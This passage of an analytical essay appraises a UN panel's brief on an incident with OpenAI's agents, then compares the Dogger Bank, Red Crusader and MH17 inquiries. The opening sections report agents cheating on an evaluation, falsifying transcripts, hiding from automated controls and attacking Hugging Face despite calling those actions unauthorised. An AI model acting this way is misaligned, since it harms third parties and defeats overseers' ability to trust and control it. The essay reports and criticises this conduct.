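The panel appears to have worked entirely from public documents, though it has not said so outright. It says it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research. Neither its summary nor its press release mentions interviews, visits to OpenAI, or any record that those organisations had not published. The numbers of agents and messages that news reports cite from the brief match those in the August report.

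Some of the panel's supporters and critics had expected it to collect and explain others' findings rather than conduct new research. While states were negotiating the resolution, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked them to specify this role. The panel's description of its mandate does not mention any power to demand records from a company.

The brief therefore does not independently confirm what Wijk and colleagues found, because the panel would have missed anything the investigators missed in OpenAI's records. The panel adds the judgement of 40 experts that the published evidence is good enough to draw conclusions from. That judgement has some value, especially to a government with no experts of its own, but none of the 40 appears to have collected any of the evidence.

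The evidence was also uneven. Wijk and colleagues had read almost nothing from before 7 July, so the brief's statements about May and June must rest mainly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Some press reports also got the dates wrong. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* described a hack of Hugging Face "between May and July", but the agents attacked Hugging Face only in July and spent the earlier weeks misusing OpenAI's own systems.

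A larger gap concerns training, which OpenAI's terms barred the August investigators from examining. Yet in the press release for the brief, the gravest concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The panel can't have learned this from METR's investigation, so it must have inferred it from research on other models or from what OpenAI said about itself. The general claim may well be right, and a good deal of research supports it, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that it explains this incident.

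### Fact, interpretation and advice

The panel says its brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later, and the brief mostly does. It is less consistent about separating what the agents did from interpretations of their actions.

Common Dreams quotes the statement that the agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned" by cheating on an evaluation and "going to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence". The cheating is documented, but calling it a goal is an interpretation, since the agents may have wanted a good score and cheated to get it. "Extreme lengths" is harder to defend, because the falsified records that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious trials, meant to fool the scorer and not people.

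A second statement is better supported. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reports, in Spanish, that the panel called the agents' conduct malicious. This is a strong word for software, but the panel gives its grounds in the same sentence. The agents identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, and the record shows that they carried them out and tried to hide them. Readers can use these facts even if they reject the word "malicious". Elsewhere, the panel specifies that the agents were hiding from the evaluator and from automated controls, which the August report supports.

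The third comes from the press release, which says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." The panel presents this as a restatement of its findings, but one incident at one company can't establish it. The same paragraph says that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, so the incident is weak evidence about how traditional safeguards perform when a company applies them properly. This was also the most widely repeated line. Common Dreams put "unraveling" in its headline, and dpa-AFX reported that current "firewalls" were unravelling, which the panel never claimed.

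The brief makes no recommendations, but its press release also quotes a panel member, Qinghua Lu, saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Several news reports, including Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*, then said that the panel was calling for stronger safeguards. Few people would object to this advice, but the panel's authority depends on not prescribing policy, and within a day it had become known for doing so.

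### Misalignment or corporate failure

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the brief's whole approach. They argue that the system did not fail technically, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves the rules weak or unenforced. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent, and argue that the panel shifted the blame from OpenAI to a model by treating the incident as a new kind of technical problem.

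Much of Tucker and colleagues' case concerns the panel's wording. For instance, the panel wrote that "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", when it might have made a company the subject of the sentence. Artifactory is software on OpenAI's side. The panel also compared the agents' reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in people, and wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues say that the agents' text shows only what output was plausible given the training data and the context, and that nobody should read intentions into it.

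The panel had anticipated part of this criticism. In a note, it explains that words such as "goal", "seek", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. It adds that the behaviours "follow from deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues quote the note and reply that the panel forgot it elsewhere. They have a point about "willingly", which describes a motive. But they go too far in dismissing the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of what an agent was about to do than of why. Investigators could compare the reasoning with the commands the agents ran, and some agents that wrote about falsifying their transcripts did falsify them.

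The two explanations are also more compatible than either side suggests. ExploitGym contained many impossible tasks, and OpenAI left its network open to misuse, as Tucker and colleagues describe. But the agents also identified some of their actions as unauthorised and carried on. By most definitions, a system that breaks a rule it has correctly stated is misaligned, regardless of who is to blame for building it that way.

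OpenAI now favours the misalignment account. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI's view gives the panel little independent support, since a company may prefer discussing a research problem shared by the whole industry to discussing its own network settings.

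Tucker and colleagues would rather the panel had started from legal liability, which they think justifies action against careless companies without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The panel did call civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the cost, but it noted the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company. These difficulties are real, and resolving the first two requires evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

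Almost no independent evidence about OpenAI was public. The panel had an outsider's detailed account of the agents, but it relied mostly on OpenAI's own account of the company. A brief based on those sources was always likely to cover the agents more fully than OpenAI. This imbalance began with the terms OpenAI set in July, though the panel also made choices, and Tucker and colleagues blame its framing.

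### Whether the panel is independent

In an earlier article, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in July that the panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The panel had also published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said that these omissions were not evidence of capture but left readers unable to check for it.

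Other scientific bodies do more to disclose or review their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. According to Morse and colleagues, an early draft of the UN resolution would have required the experts to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests fully. Disclosure to the UN would not by itself make those interests public.

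The July article raised two further problems that bear on the brief. The panel had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers without explaining how it corrected for this. It had also not explained how it chose its topics. The article noted that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its best-known members, while stressing that it did not doubt their integrity. Bengio has warned about loss of control for years, and that was the subject of the first thematic brief. An incident this serious would have been an obvious choice for almost any panel, but a published method for choosing topics would have made that easier to show.

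The September press release answers one of these criticisms. The July article had asked whether governments would filter the panel's work as they do the IPCC's, and had called for a firm separation between the panel and its secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates. According to the release, the secretariat supports the panel without directing its scientific work, and the UN does not approve the findings. The release does not address members' interests, the size of donations, or what happens when members disagree. The last omission matters because the panel's mandate is to document disagreement, and in July it had reported only that no member endorsed every point. The panel does not appear to have replied directly to either article.

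The critics disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Omidyar Network has given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published both articles. Others criticized the panel from the opposite direction. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the preliminary report "toothless" and blamed the panel's mandate to assess risk without any authority to act.

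Secretary-General António Guterres strongly endorsed the brief on the day it appeared, the same day that 22 countries issued a declaration on human control of AI. His support shows that the brief had political weight, but he had also chosen the shortlist from which the Assembly appointed its authors. He invited experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage further with the panel, which might eventually give it evidence that the companies have not published, if they are willing to share it.

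## The Dogger Bank inquiry of 1905 and the rule that inquiries state only facts

In 1899, a peace conference at The Hague gave governments a standard procedure for inquiring into disputes and restricted these inquiries to facts. The first commission to use the procedure went beyond the facts because the two governments that created it asked it to.

### The Hague rules

The 1899 *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, reproduced by the University of Minnesota, covers commissions of inquiry in Articles 9 to 14. Article 9 recommends a commission when diplomacy has failed and two states disagree about facts, but only in disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests". States did not have to accept one, and because each government judged for itself whether a dispute involved its honour, it could use the exception to avoid an inquiry into almost any serious dispute.

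The disputing states had to set up each commission by a special agreement, which defined the facts to examine and the commissioners' powers. Unless they agreed otherwise, each side named two members and those four chose a fifth. The commission had to hear both sides. Both governments promised to supply evidence "as fully as they may think possible", which left each to decide what to hand over.

Article 14 limited the report to a statement of facts. The report was not an arbitral award, and governments kept "entire freedom" to decide what to do about it. Under the same treaty's stricter rules for arbitration, the parties promised in advance to comply with the result, and the tribunal could require documents and record any refusal. An inquiry was meant to be easier for governments to accept because, at worst, it would produce an unwelcome account of what had happened.

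### The shooting

In October 1904, Russia was at war with Japan and sent its Baltic Fleet around the world to join the fighting. On the way, the fleet fired on British fishing boats. The commissioners' report, reprinted in English in the U.S. Department of State's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905), explains how this happened. Russian agents had warned the commander, Admiral Rozhdestvensky, to expect attacks by torpedo boats, and he left Danish waters a day early after hearing of suspicious vessels off Norway. On the evening of 21 October, a Russian transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble opened fire on a Swedish ship and some other vessels. The transport's commander then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking him on all sides. Rozhdestvensky estimated that the attackers could reach his division at about one in the morning.

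At about that hour, his division came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull, fishing near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. Lookouts on the flagship saw a green rocket, a routine signal to the trawlers about which way to trawl. They then saw a vessel without lights that seemed to be heading towards them, and took it for a torpedo boat. The admiral ordered his ships to fire. In ten to twelve minutes they killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler and damaged five others. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the *Aurora*. Another Russian division had met the same fishing fleet earlier, turned a searchlight on the nearest boats, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

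Some British newspapers called for war, and war was a real danger because Britain was Japan's ally. The Spectator (1904), a London weekly, argued that Britain could not accept a purely Russian inquiry, since nobody can judge his own case. It conceded that a prompt Russian court martial might have been enough, but Russia had defended its ships' conduct instead.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* credits France with suggesting a Hague commission. The Conversation's *Churkin's promise* credits Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, with combining that format with elements of a court martial. It adds that Russia accepted after Britain threatened to use the Royal Navy to keep the Russian fleet in Vigo, the Spanish port where it had stopped. The Convention required Russia's consent, which Russia gave under some pressure.

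### A mandate to assign blame

The two governments signed their special agreement on 25 November 1904. The UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904) shows that they departed from the Convention by appointing only one member each, both senior naval officers, and by asking France and the United States to choose one naval officer each. Those four were to agree on a fifth, and if they could not, the Emperor of Austria would choose. The fifth member was an Austrian admiral.

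The larger change was in Article II, which required the commission to report on all the circumstances, particularly where responsibility lay and "the degree of blame" attaching to any subjects of the two countries, or of any other country, found responsible. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's summary describes this as the blame attaching to the two states, but the agreement refers to individuals. Blame is a question for a court, and the Convention had limited commissions to facts. The dispute also hardly fitted Article 9. The American jurist John Bassett Moore later argued that it had involved both national honour and vital interests.

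*International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016) uses this history to answer lawyers who complain that modern commissions have strayed from their traditional role of finding facts. It argues that the role was never limited to facts, because the first Hague commission could also decide on responsibility and blame. This seems right, although the article also claims that the commission had authority over punishment, which Article II does not mention.

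The agreement gave the commission no more power to obtain evidence than the Convention had. Each government promised to supply what the commission needed "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", and no one could overrule a refusal.

### What the admirals found

The commission sat in Paris in January and February 1905. The Conversation describes the hearings as much like a criminal trial, with representatives of each government cross-examining the other side's witnesses and experts in front of the world's press. Fishermen came from Hull to testify, and Russia sent four officers, who maintained that Japanese torpedo boats had attacked the fleet.

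The commissioners agreed unanimously that the trawlers had committed no hostile act. The majority also found that no torpedo boats were among or near the trawlers, and that opening fire was therefore "not justifiable". They held Rozhdestvensky responsible for the firing and its results, and thought the firing to starboard lasted too long.

The Russian commissioner, Admiral Dubasov, disagreed. He was convinced that suspicious vessels had approached the squadron with hostile intent and provoked the firing. He disputed a finding of fact and did not argue that a fleet may fire on fishing boats. If he had been right about the torpedo boats, the judgement against his fellow admiral would have had no basis. A report confined to facts would therefore have divided the commission at the same point.

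The majority were surer that no torpedo boats had been present than of what the Russians had fired at. The report treats the shells that hit the *Aurora* as grounds for supposing that the lookouts had mistaken that ship, "and perhaps even some other Russian vessels", for torpedo boats. The commissioners also wrote that they lacked important information about why the firing to port had continued. The Conversation's account is less cautious, saying that the commission sided with the British argument that the battleships had mistaken two of their own cruisers for the enemy.

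They did not say who had that information, but Russia probably had some of it. The British naval historian Julian Corbett wrote that the Russians had concealed the damage to the *Aurora* and that Britain learned of it only by deciphering an intercepted wireless message. He added that no officer from the ship appeared before the commission and that Russia did not produce its logs. Corbett was hardly neutral, but if his account is right, the agreement allowed this, because it let each government decide what it could supply. The commission could still reach its main finding because British witnesses had seen the event and Britain could intercept messages itself. Australia had no such independent evidence when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

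The commissioners softened their judgement with concessions to the admiral. The majority considered his standing orders "in no way excessive" in wartime. All five agreed that he had personally done everything he could to stop his ships from firing on boats they had recognised as trawlers, and that his uncertainty about the danger justified him in sailing on. The majority only regretted that he had not told the authorities, as he passed through the Strait of Dover, that the boats needed help. In the last paragraph, all the commissioners declared that their findings did not "cast any discredit upon the military qualities or the humanity" of Rozhdestvensky or his men.

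Although the two governments had asked the inquiry to determine the degree of blame, the word "blame" does not appear in the English text of the report. The final paragraph comes closest to answering them, by implying that the admiral was responsible but not disgraced.

### Why both governments accepted the result

Russia paid compensation of £65,000, or about $300,000, and the dispute ended. The payment is weaker evidence that Russia accepted the findings than it looks, because Russia had offered to pay before the commissioners reported, while still denying responsibility. The two governments presented their final arguments in mid-February, less than two weeks before the report. According to The Spectator (1905), the Russian side argued that the shooting had occurred in the legitimate performance of military duties and that nobody was to blame. A press cable from Paris, *North Sea Commission*,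 adds that the Russian agents nevertheless offered to compensate the victims and proposed that the arbitration court at The Hague set the amount.

The wish to avoid war explains this offer better than anything the commissioners wrote. It also explains why there was an inquiry, since Russia could not risk fighting Britain as well as Japan. Agreeing to hold the inquiry seems to have done more to prevent a war than its findings did, because the danger had largely passed before the commission met. The British government told its navy on 11 November that the crisis was over, two weeks before the agreement was signed and more than three months before the report.

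The report's wording helped keep both governments from repudiating it. The commissioners held the Russian admiral responsible but protected his reputation, and they did not condemn the Russian state or the agents whose warnings had alarmed him. The British had the finding they wanted. Some of them suspected that the majority of commissioners had watered down the rest, but The Spectator (1905) defended the concessions as accurate, because the admiral had sincerely believed that his fleet was in danger. *The Dogger Bank Verdict* (1905), an editorial in New Zealand's Cromwell Argus, called the report a fair attempt to "split the difference".

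The mixed membership gave Russia a place inside the report to record its disagreement, so its government had less need to attack the report from outside. The agreement required all the members to sign but allowed a majority to decide. Dubasov, the Russian member, dissented on the central point but could not block the result. He seems to have been the only dissenter, so the majority must have included the admiral from France, Russia's ally. Russia therefore could not easily dismiss the finding as British propaganda.

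Russia's later conduct suggests that it didn't see the outcome as a humiliation. The Conversation reports that at the second Hague conference, in 1907, the Russian delegation tried to remove the rule that limited commissions to facts. The other delegates refused because they feared laying the groundwork for an international criminal court. The revised convention, in the text held by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, also kept the exception for honour and vital interests, even though Britain and Russia had recently ignored it and their inquiry had succeeded.

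States made little use of the procedure afterwards. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry* lists five commissions that the Court has administered since 1899. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports, dated from 1905 to 1962, all about incidents involving ships.

### Neutral members: the Red Crusader

The last of the five allows a rough comparison, because its members came only from countries outside the dispute and nobody expected a war. On 29 May 1961, a Danish fisheries inspection ship, the *Niels Ebbesen*, arrested a Scottish trawler, the *Red Crusader*, near the Faroe Islands. The trawler's skipper at first followed the Danish ship towards port. He then locked up the two sailors the Danes had put aboard and fled, and the Danish captain opened fire.

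*Exchange of Notes* (1961), in the UK Treaty Series, contains the agreement that Britain and Denmark reached that November. The agreement named three commissioners, whom Hansard (1962), the official record of the British Parliament, identifies as a Belgian professor, the legal adviser to the French foreign ministry and the Dutch inspector-general of shipping. They were to hold their hearings in private and decide by majority. They were to investigate the facts and circumstances of the arrest and what followed, and the agreement did not mention responsibility or blame. However, the two governments promised to accept the findings as final, and so gave up much of the freedom that the Hague rules had left them.

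The commissioners took only four months. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident* summarises their findings. From radar records, they found that the trawler had been inside the fishing limit for fourteen minutes with its gear not stowed, but they found no proof that it had been fishing. They also found that the skipper's escape did not justify "such violent action" by the Danish captain, who should have tried other means first, and they called the conduct of the British naval officers who had intervened "impeccable". These are judgements, though the agreement had asked only for facts. Hansard records that a British minister nevertheless described them to Parliament as "findings of fact".

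Britain accepted the findings as final, as it had promised. Denmark's defence minister said that his government did not currently intend to change its rules on firing live rounds in response to the report, according to Hansard's *Fisheries Danish inspection vessels*. Denmark also had counter-charges against the skipper. Each government kept its own view of the law, but both agreed to end the dispute. They waived all their claims, and the trawler's owners dropped theirs for compensation, according to Hansard's *Scottish trawler Red Crusader incident*.

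Russia paid even though it was free to ignore the inquiry's findings, while Denmark had promised to accept the findings of another inquiry and paid nothing. The cases differ in other ways, since the fishermen from Hull had done nothing wrong and the Scottish skipper had escaped from arrest. But they suggest that neutral members and a promise to accept the findings as final can establish what happened without determining what anyone will do about it.

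### What the United Nations kept

On 9 December 1991, the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Fact-finding, which set non-binding guidelines for missions concerned with international peace and security. It kept the central Hague rule that missions should limit their reports to findings of fact. A mission still needs a state's permission to enter its territory, although a state that refuses is expected to give its reasons. The states directly concerned should have a chance to give their views on the facts, much as Article 10 of the 1899 treaty required a commission to hear both sides.

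The Declaration dropped the exception for honour and vital interests, which would have excluded many of the disputes most likely to threaten peace. It also lets the Security Council, the General Assembly or the Secretary-General send a mission, so the states in dispute no longer have to write the mandate or choose the members.

UN practice has since moved away from the rule that inquiries state only facts. *Commissions of Inquiry* (2014) observes that the mandates of UN commissions now regularly include assessing whether particular parties have violated human rights law or the laws of war. Britain and Russia also asked for a judgement in 1904, but Russia had signed the request, so it could not object that it had never agreed to be judged. A state that a UN commission judges today may be able to make that objection.

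## Air accident investigation and flight MH17

Britain and Russia wrote the rules of their inquiry after the shooting, whereas governments agreed those for civil aviation in advance. The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges a state to open an inquiry when an aircraft from another member state has a fatal accident on its territory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets out the procedure in the treaty's Annex 13, which it first adopted in 1951. The annex's standards bind every member, although a state may notify ICAO that its own practice differs from them.

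### How Annex 13 works

ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the current edition, makes every inquiry under it a safety investigation whose only aim is to prevent accidents. Investigators look for causes but do not say whether anyone was negligent. For example, they might find that a pilot set the flaps wrongly, a warning horn failed and the airline had trained its crews badly, and they might recommend a new checklist. Under the annex's definitions, naming a cause implies no fault, and a safety recommendation creates no presumption of blame. Any proceedings about blame must be separate from the safety investigation.

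The state where the accident happened leads the investigation, through an authority that must be independent of its aviation regulator. It may delegate all or part of the work to another state that agrees. If the accident happened over the high seas, the state that registered the aircraft leads. If the state where the accident happened does nothing, the other states involved can ask to take over, and can go ahead if they get no answer within thirty days. This rule gives them no right to visit the crash site, so they have to use whatever information they can get.

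Four other states have a right to take part: those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the one where its airline is based. Each may appoint an accredited representative, usually one of its own accident investigators. According to guidance from the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation branch, these representatives may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join discussions of the causes. In return, they must hand over everything relevant they have and keep the proceedings confidential.

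The airline and the manufacturer can propose advisers, who work under these representatives. This lets investigators get help from the company that understands the aircraft best without letting it run the investigation. Some proposals for investigating AI incidents borrow this arrangement. A state whose only connection to the accident is that its citizens died has a weaker position. It may send an expert, who can visit the site but sees only the facts the lead state has approved for release.

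Annex 13 also bars the lead state from releasing cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for other purposes, such as a trial, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. States must keep cockpit audio from the public. These rules are meant to encourage people to speak openly to investigators, but a pilot who does so still takes some risk because the authority can allow release.

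Before publishing, the lead state sends its draft to the participating states, which usually have thirty days to comment. The lead state must then either amend the report to reflect each comment or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comment. A state that loses a technical argument can therefore have its objection published with the report, but it can't remove anything. OpenAI had more control over the METR and Redwood report than participating states have over these drafts.

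Investigators may address recommendations to any state. The recipient can refuse to act, but within ninety days it must explain why, or report what it has done or is considering. If new and significant evidence appears after the investigation closes, the lead state must reopen it. ICAO's own inquiries into Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983, show how much such evidence can change an inquiry's findings.

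Two of these rules were weaker in 2014. ICAO made an independent investigation authority a binding standard only in 2016, and did the same for investigators' access to evidence in 2018.

### Ukraine gives up the investigation

Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when a missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. Ukrainian forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists in the area, and the wreckage fell on territory that the separatists held. Four days later, the UN Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, called for a full and independent international investigation in line with civil aviation guidelines.

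Under Annex 13, Ukraine was responsible for leading the investigation. But it was a party to the war, its army had the type of missile that investigators soon suspected had hit the plane, and its officials had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, while MH17 was flying at 33,000. On 23 and 24 July, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents and disasters. Without that agreement, the Netherlands would have had only the limited rights of a state whose citizens had died.

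The delegation moved the investigation from Ukraine to the Netherlands, which also had a stake in the outcome. The Netherlands had lost 196 citizens and badly wanted an answer, but it had much less reason than Ukraine to prefer a particular one. The Dutch Safety Board staffed the investigation mostly with Dutch specialists, and other countries took part through accredited representatives. The board's *Appendices to report Crash of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17* (2015) lists representatives from Ukraine, Malaysia, the United States, Britain, Australia and Russia. Australia and Russia qualified because they had supplied information on request. Russia supplied radar and communications data. ICAO sent an observer.

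The investigators had trouble reaching the evidence. Separatists gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, who passed them on, and British investigators helped read them within ten days of the crash. The wreckage took much longer to recover. Dutch investigators waited in eastern Ukraine for safe passage until August and then went home. Recovery began on 16 November, with help from local people, Ukraine's emergency service and European monitors, and further pieces arrived until the following May.

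For four months, the main physical evidence lay in a war zone without a proper chain of custody. Someone could have removed or planted individual pieces. It would have been much harder to falsify the damage to the aircraft, the fragments in the cockpit and in a crew member's body, the traces of explosive and paint, and the sound on the cockpit recorder so that they all indicated the same weapon. The board based its conclusion on this combination of evidence, which it said only one kind of missile system could explain.

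### What each investigation was asked and found

Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Ukraine formed a joint investigation team in August 2014 to run the criminal inquiry, and Malaysia joined later that year. Dutch prosecutors led it.

| | Safety investigation | Criminal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What caused the crash, and why was the aircraft flying there? | Who was responsible, and could a court convict them? |
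| Russia's position | Accredited representative | Not a member; received requests for legal assistance |
| Main evidence | Recorders, wreckage, fragments, radar data and simulations | Physical evidence from the crash, with intercepted calls, phone records, witnesses, photographs and videos |
| Weapon | Buk surface-to-air missile | Buk surface-to-air missile |
| Launch site | Somewhere in an area of 320 square kilometres | A field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory |
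| Responsibility | None assigned | A launcher from a Russian army brigade; four named suspects |

The board published its final report on 13 October 2015. It identified the warhead as a 9N314M, which had exploded just above and to the left of the cockpit. The report did not name who fired the missile because the board "was not empowered to address questions of responsibility", according to The Jordan Times' *Flight MH17 shot down by Russian-built Buk missile* (2015).

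The Dutch Safety Board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash* explains that finding the exact launch site would take further forensic work, which was also outside the Board's mandate. But anyone could compare the 320-square-kilometre launch area with a map of the fighting and see that separatists held most of it. A report that assigns no blame can still give readers most of what they need to assign it themselves, and both the Russian government and the families of the dead read this one that way.

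The board was free to criticise everyone else, including Ukraine, which had given it the case. According to BBC News' *MH17 report*, the board found that Ukraine should have closed its airspace, since about 16 military aircraft had been shot down there in the preceding weeks. On the day of the crash, 160 airliners flew over the area. The Independent reported that Malaysia Airlines had made no additional risk assessment, although the board also found that the airline had followed the regulations. Under Annex 13, these are contributing factors and do not imply fault. Ukrainian officials might still have read the findings as blame, but an investigator controlled by Ukraine would have been unlikely to make them.

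The board also criticised ICAO. UN News' *Dutch Safety Board’s final report on flight MH17 crash in Ukraine* (2015) reported that ICAO's council president replied that the organisation would review the recommendations and respond "as needed". When the board checked progress in 2019, it found that airlines were assessing the risks of conflict zones more carefully, but states at war still rarely closed their airspace. In January 2020, Iran left its airspace open after firing missiles at American bases in Iraq, and hours later its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people.

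In 2016 the criminal team announced that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there after the attack. In 2018 it identified the owner as the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, and in 2019 it named four suspects, three Russians and a Ukrainian. Much of this was possible because of the intercepted calls and the videos of the launcher on the road, which would have been of little use to an investigation into the technical cause of a crash.

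The safety and criminal investigations were separate but had some contact. The board's investigators attended a forensic meeting of the criminal team in September 2014, and in March 2015 the board gave prosecutors the flight data, which Annex 13 protects less strictly than the cockpit voice recording. Both investigations used the Netherlands Forensic Institute. But Dutch law bars prosecutors from using the board's reports as evidence, so they had to establish the cause of the crash again with their own expert reports. This was slow, but it meant that the Buk finding was examined a second time and defence lawyers could challenge it.

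### Russia's objections

Russia complained that Ukraine belonged to the criminal investigation team and Russia did not. Russia described Ukraine as a suspect, and Ukraine's security service had supplied many of the intercepted calls. The prosecutors replied that they needed Ukraine's cooperation because the crime had happened there, and that they had checked Ukrainian material against other sources, such as phone-mast data. The court that later tried the case accepted that Ukraine had an interest and treated the intercepts with caution, but found no sign that anyone had manipulated them.

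This is a fair answer on the evidence, but it doesn't fully address the point about membership. A team that includes one of two rival suspects will look partial to the other, however carefully it works. But it is hard to see how Russia could have joined, since investigators would have been sharing information about confidential witnesses with a state whose soldiers might be suspects.

The same complaint is much weaker against the safety investigation. According to the board's records, seven Russians attended its first progress meeting, in February 2015, and six attended each of the next two. At the second meeting, Russia had the largest foreign delegation. Russia could inspect the evidence and comment on the draft, and the board published an appendix on the consultation. Russia still rejected the result. Membership allowed Russia to object from inside the investigation, as it had allowed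 Admiral Dubasov to do in 1905, but this time Russia had less reason to settle and also kept attacking the investigation from outside.

Russia's account of the evidence changed several times. In July 2014 its defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner. The board found no military aircraft in the radar images, and the nearest of three other airliners was 33 kilometres away, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *No military aircraft flying above eastern Ukraine at same time as MH17*. By 2015 Almaz-Antey, the Russian company that makes the Buk, accepted that a Buk had destroyed MH17. But Flying's *Dutch Safety Board* reports that the company proposed a different model and launch location, which would have pointed towards Ukraine. It presented this case a few hours before the board published its report.

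The dispute had therefore narrowed to two technical questions that physical evidence could help answer. Almaz-Antey argued that a 9N314M warhead would have left many butterfly-shaped holes, and that the wreckage had none. The board replied that it had found fragments of that shape in the cockpit and in a crew member's body. It had recovered only a few, so the company's question about the number was reasonable, but an older warhead without such fragments could not have left any.

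Radar data caused a longer argument. Russia gave the board a recording of a radar screen but not the underlying data, which it said it had not kept because the crash was outside its territory. The board answered that ICAO's rules required states to keep such data. In September 2016, days before the criminal team presented its first findings, Russia produced data from another radar and said the data showed no missile coming from separatist territory. The prosecutors' experts concluded that the radar could have missed such a small, fast object. In 2018, Russia claimed that serial numbers on the missile's parts proved it had belonged to Ukraine since 1986. The criminal team pointed out that Russia had supplied inaccurate information before.

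Russia had a better argument about secrecy. The United States said it had seen the launch but did not publish its satellite images. The Dutch Safety Board checked its findings against classified material from Dutch and foreign intelligence services and reported that the material confirmed them, but it could not disclose any of the material. This may reassure readers who already trust the board, but it can't persuade anyone else, so the public case has to be convincing without it. That case was strong enough on the weapon, which is probably why even the manufacturer came to agree that it was a Buk missile.

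### The tribunal, the trial and the rulings of 2025

The five countries in the criminal team wanted the Security Council to create an international tribunal. On 29 July 2015, eleven of the fifteen members voted for it, Angola, China and Venezuela abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The Russian ambassador argued that a tribunal was premature while investigations continued, that no earlier air disaster had led to one, and that it would not be impartial. The first argument had some merit, as neither investigation had yet reported, but Russia did not try to revive the idea after they had.

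The five countries then agreed to hold the trial in the Netherlands, under Dutch law. On 17 November 2022, the Hague District Court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko of murder and of causing the aircraft to crash, and sentenced them to life imprisonment in their absence. It found that they had helped bring the launcher into position. It did not establish who had fired the missile, but thought the crew had probably mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft.

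The court acquitted the fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, the only one to send lawyers. It found too little evidence that he had contributed to the use of the missile. His acquittal strengthens the court's credibility more than the convictions do, because it shows that the judges were willing to reject part of the prosecution's case against a Russian whom the public already assumed to be guilty. None of the three convicted men has served any of his sentence, and Russia does not extradite its citizens.

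In February 2023, the criminal investigation team suspended its work without building a case against the people who had supplied the missile. It said it had strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the decision to give the separatists the missile system, but not enough evidence for any further prosecutions. As head of state, Putin was in any case immune from Dutch prosecution. The team kept a line open for witnesses.

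Two other bodies ruled on Russia's responsibility as a state in 2025. On 12 May, ICAO's Council upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. It used the treaty's dispute procedure, which is separate from Annex 13, so ICAO can hold a state responsible for shooting down an aircraft even though its rules keep blame out of accident reports. The Council is made up of representatives of 36 governments, so a sceptic may reasonably give its vote less weight than a court's judgment.

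The European Court of Human Rights gave such a judgment on 9 July. It unanimously held Russia responsible for the loss of the aircraft and for failing to investigate it properly, and found that Russia's denials and lack of cooperation had added to the relatives' suffering. The judges did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because they held Russia responsible for both. A criminal court could not have ruled on that basis, because it had to establish what each defendant had done.

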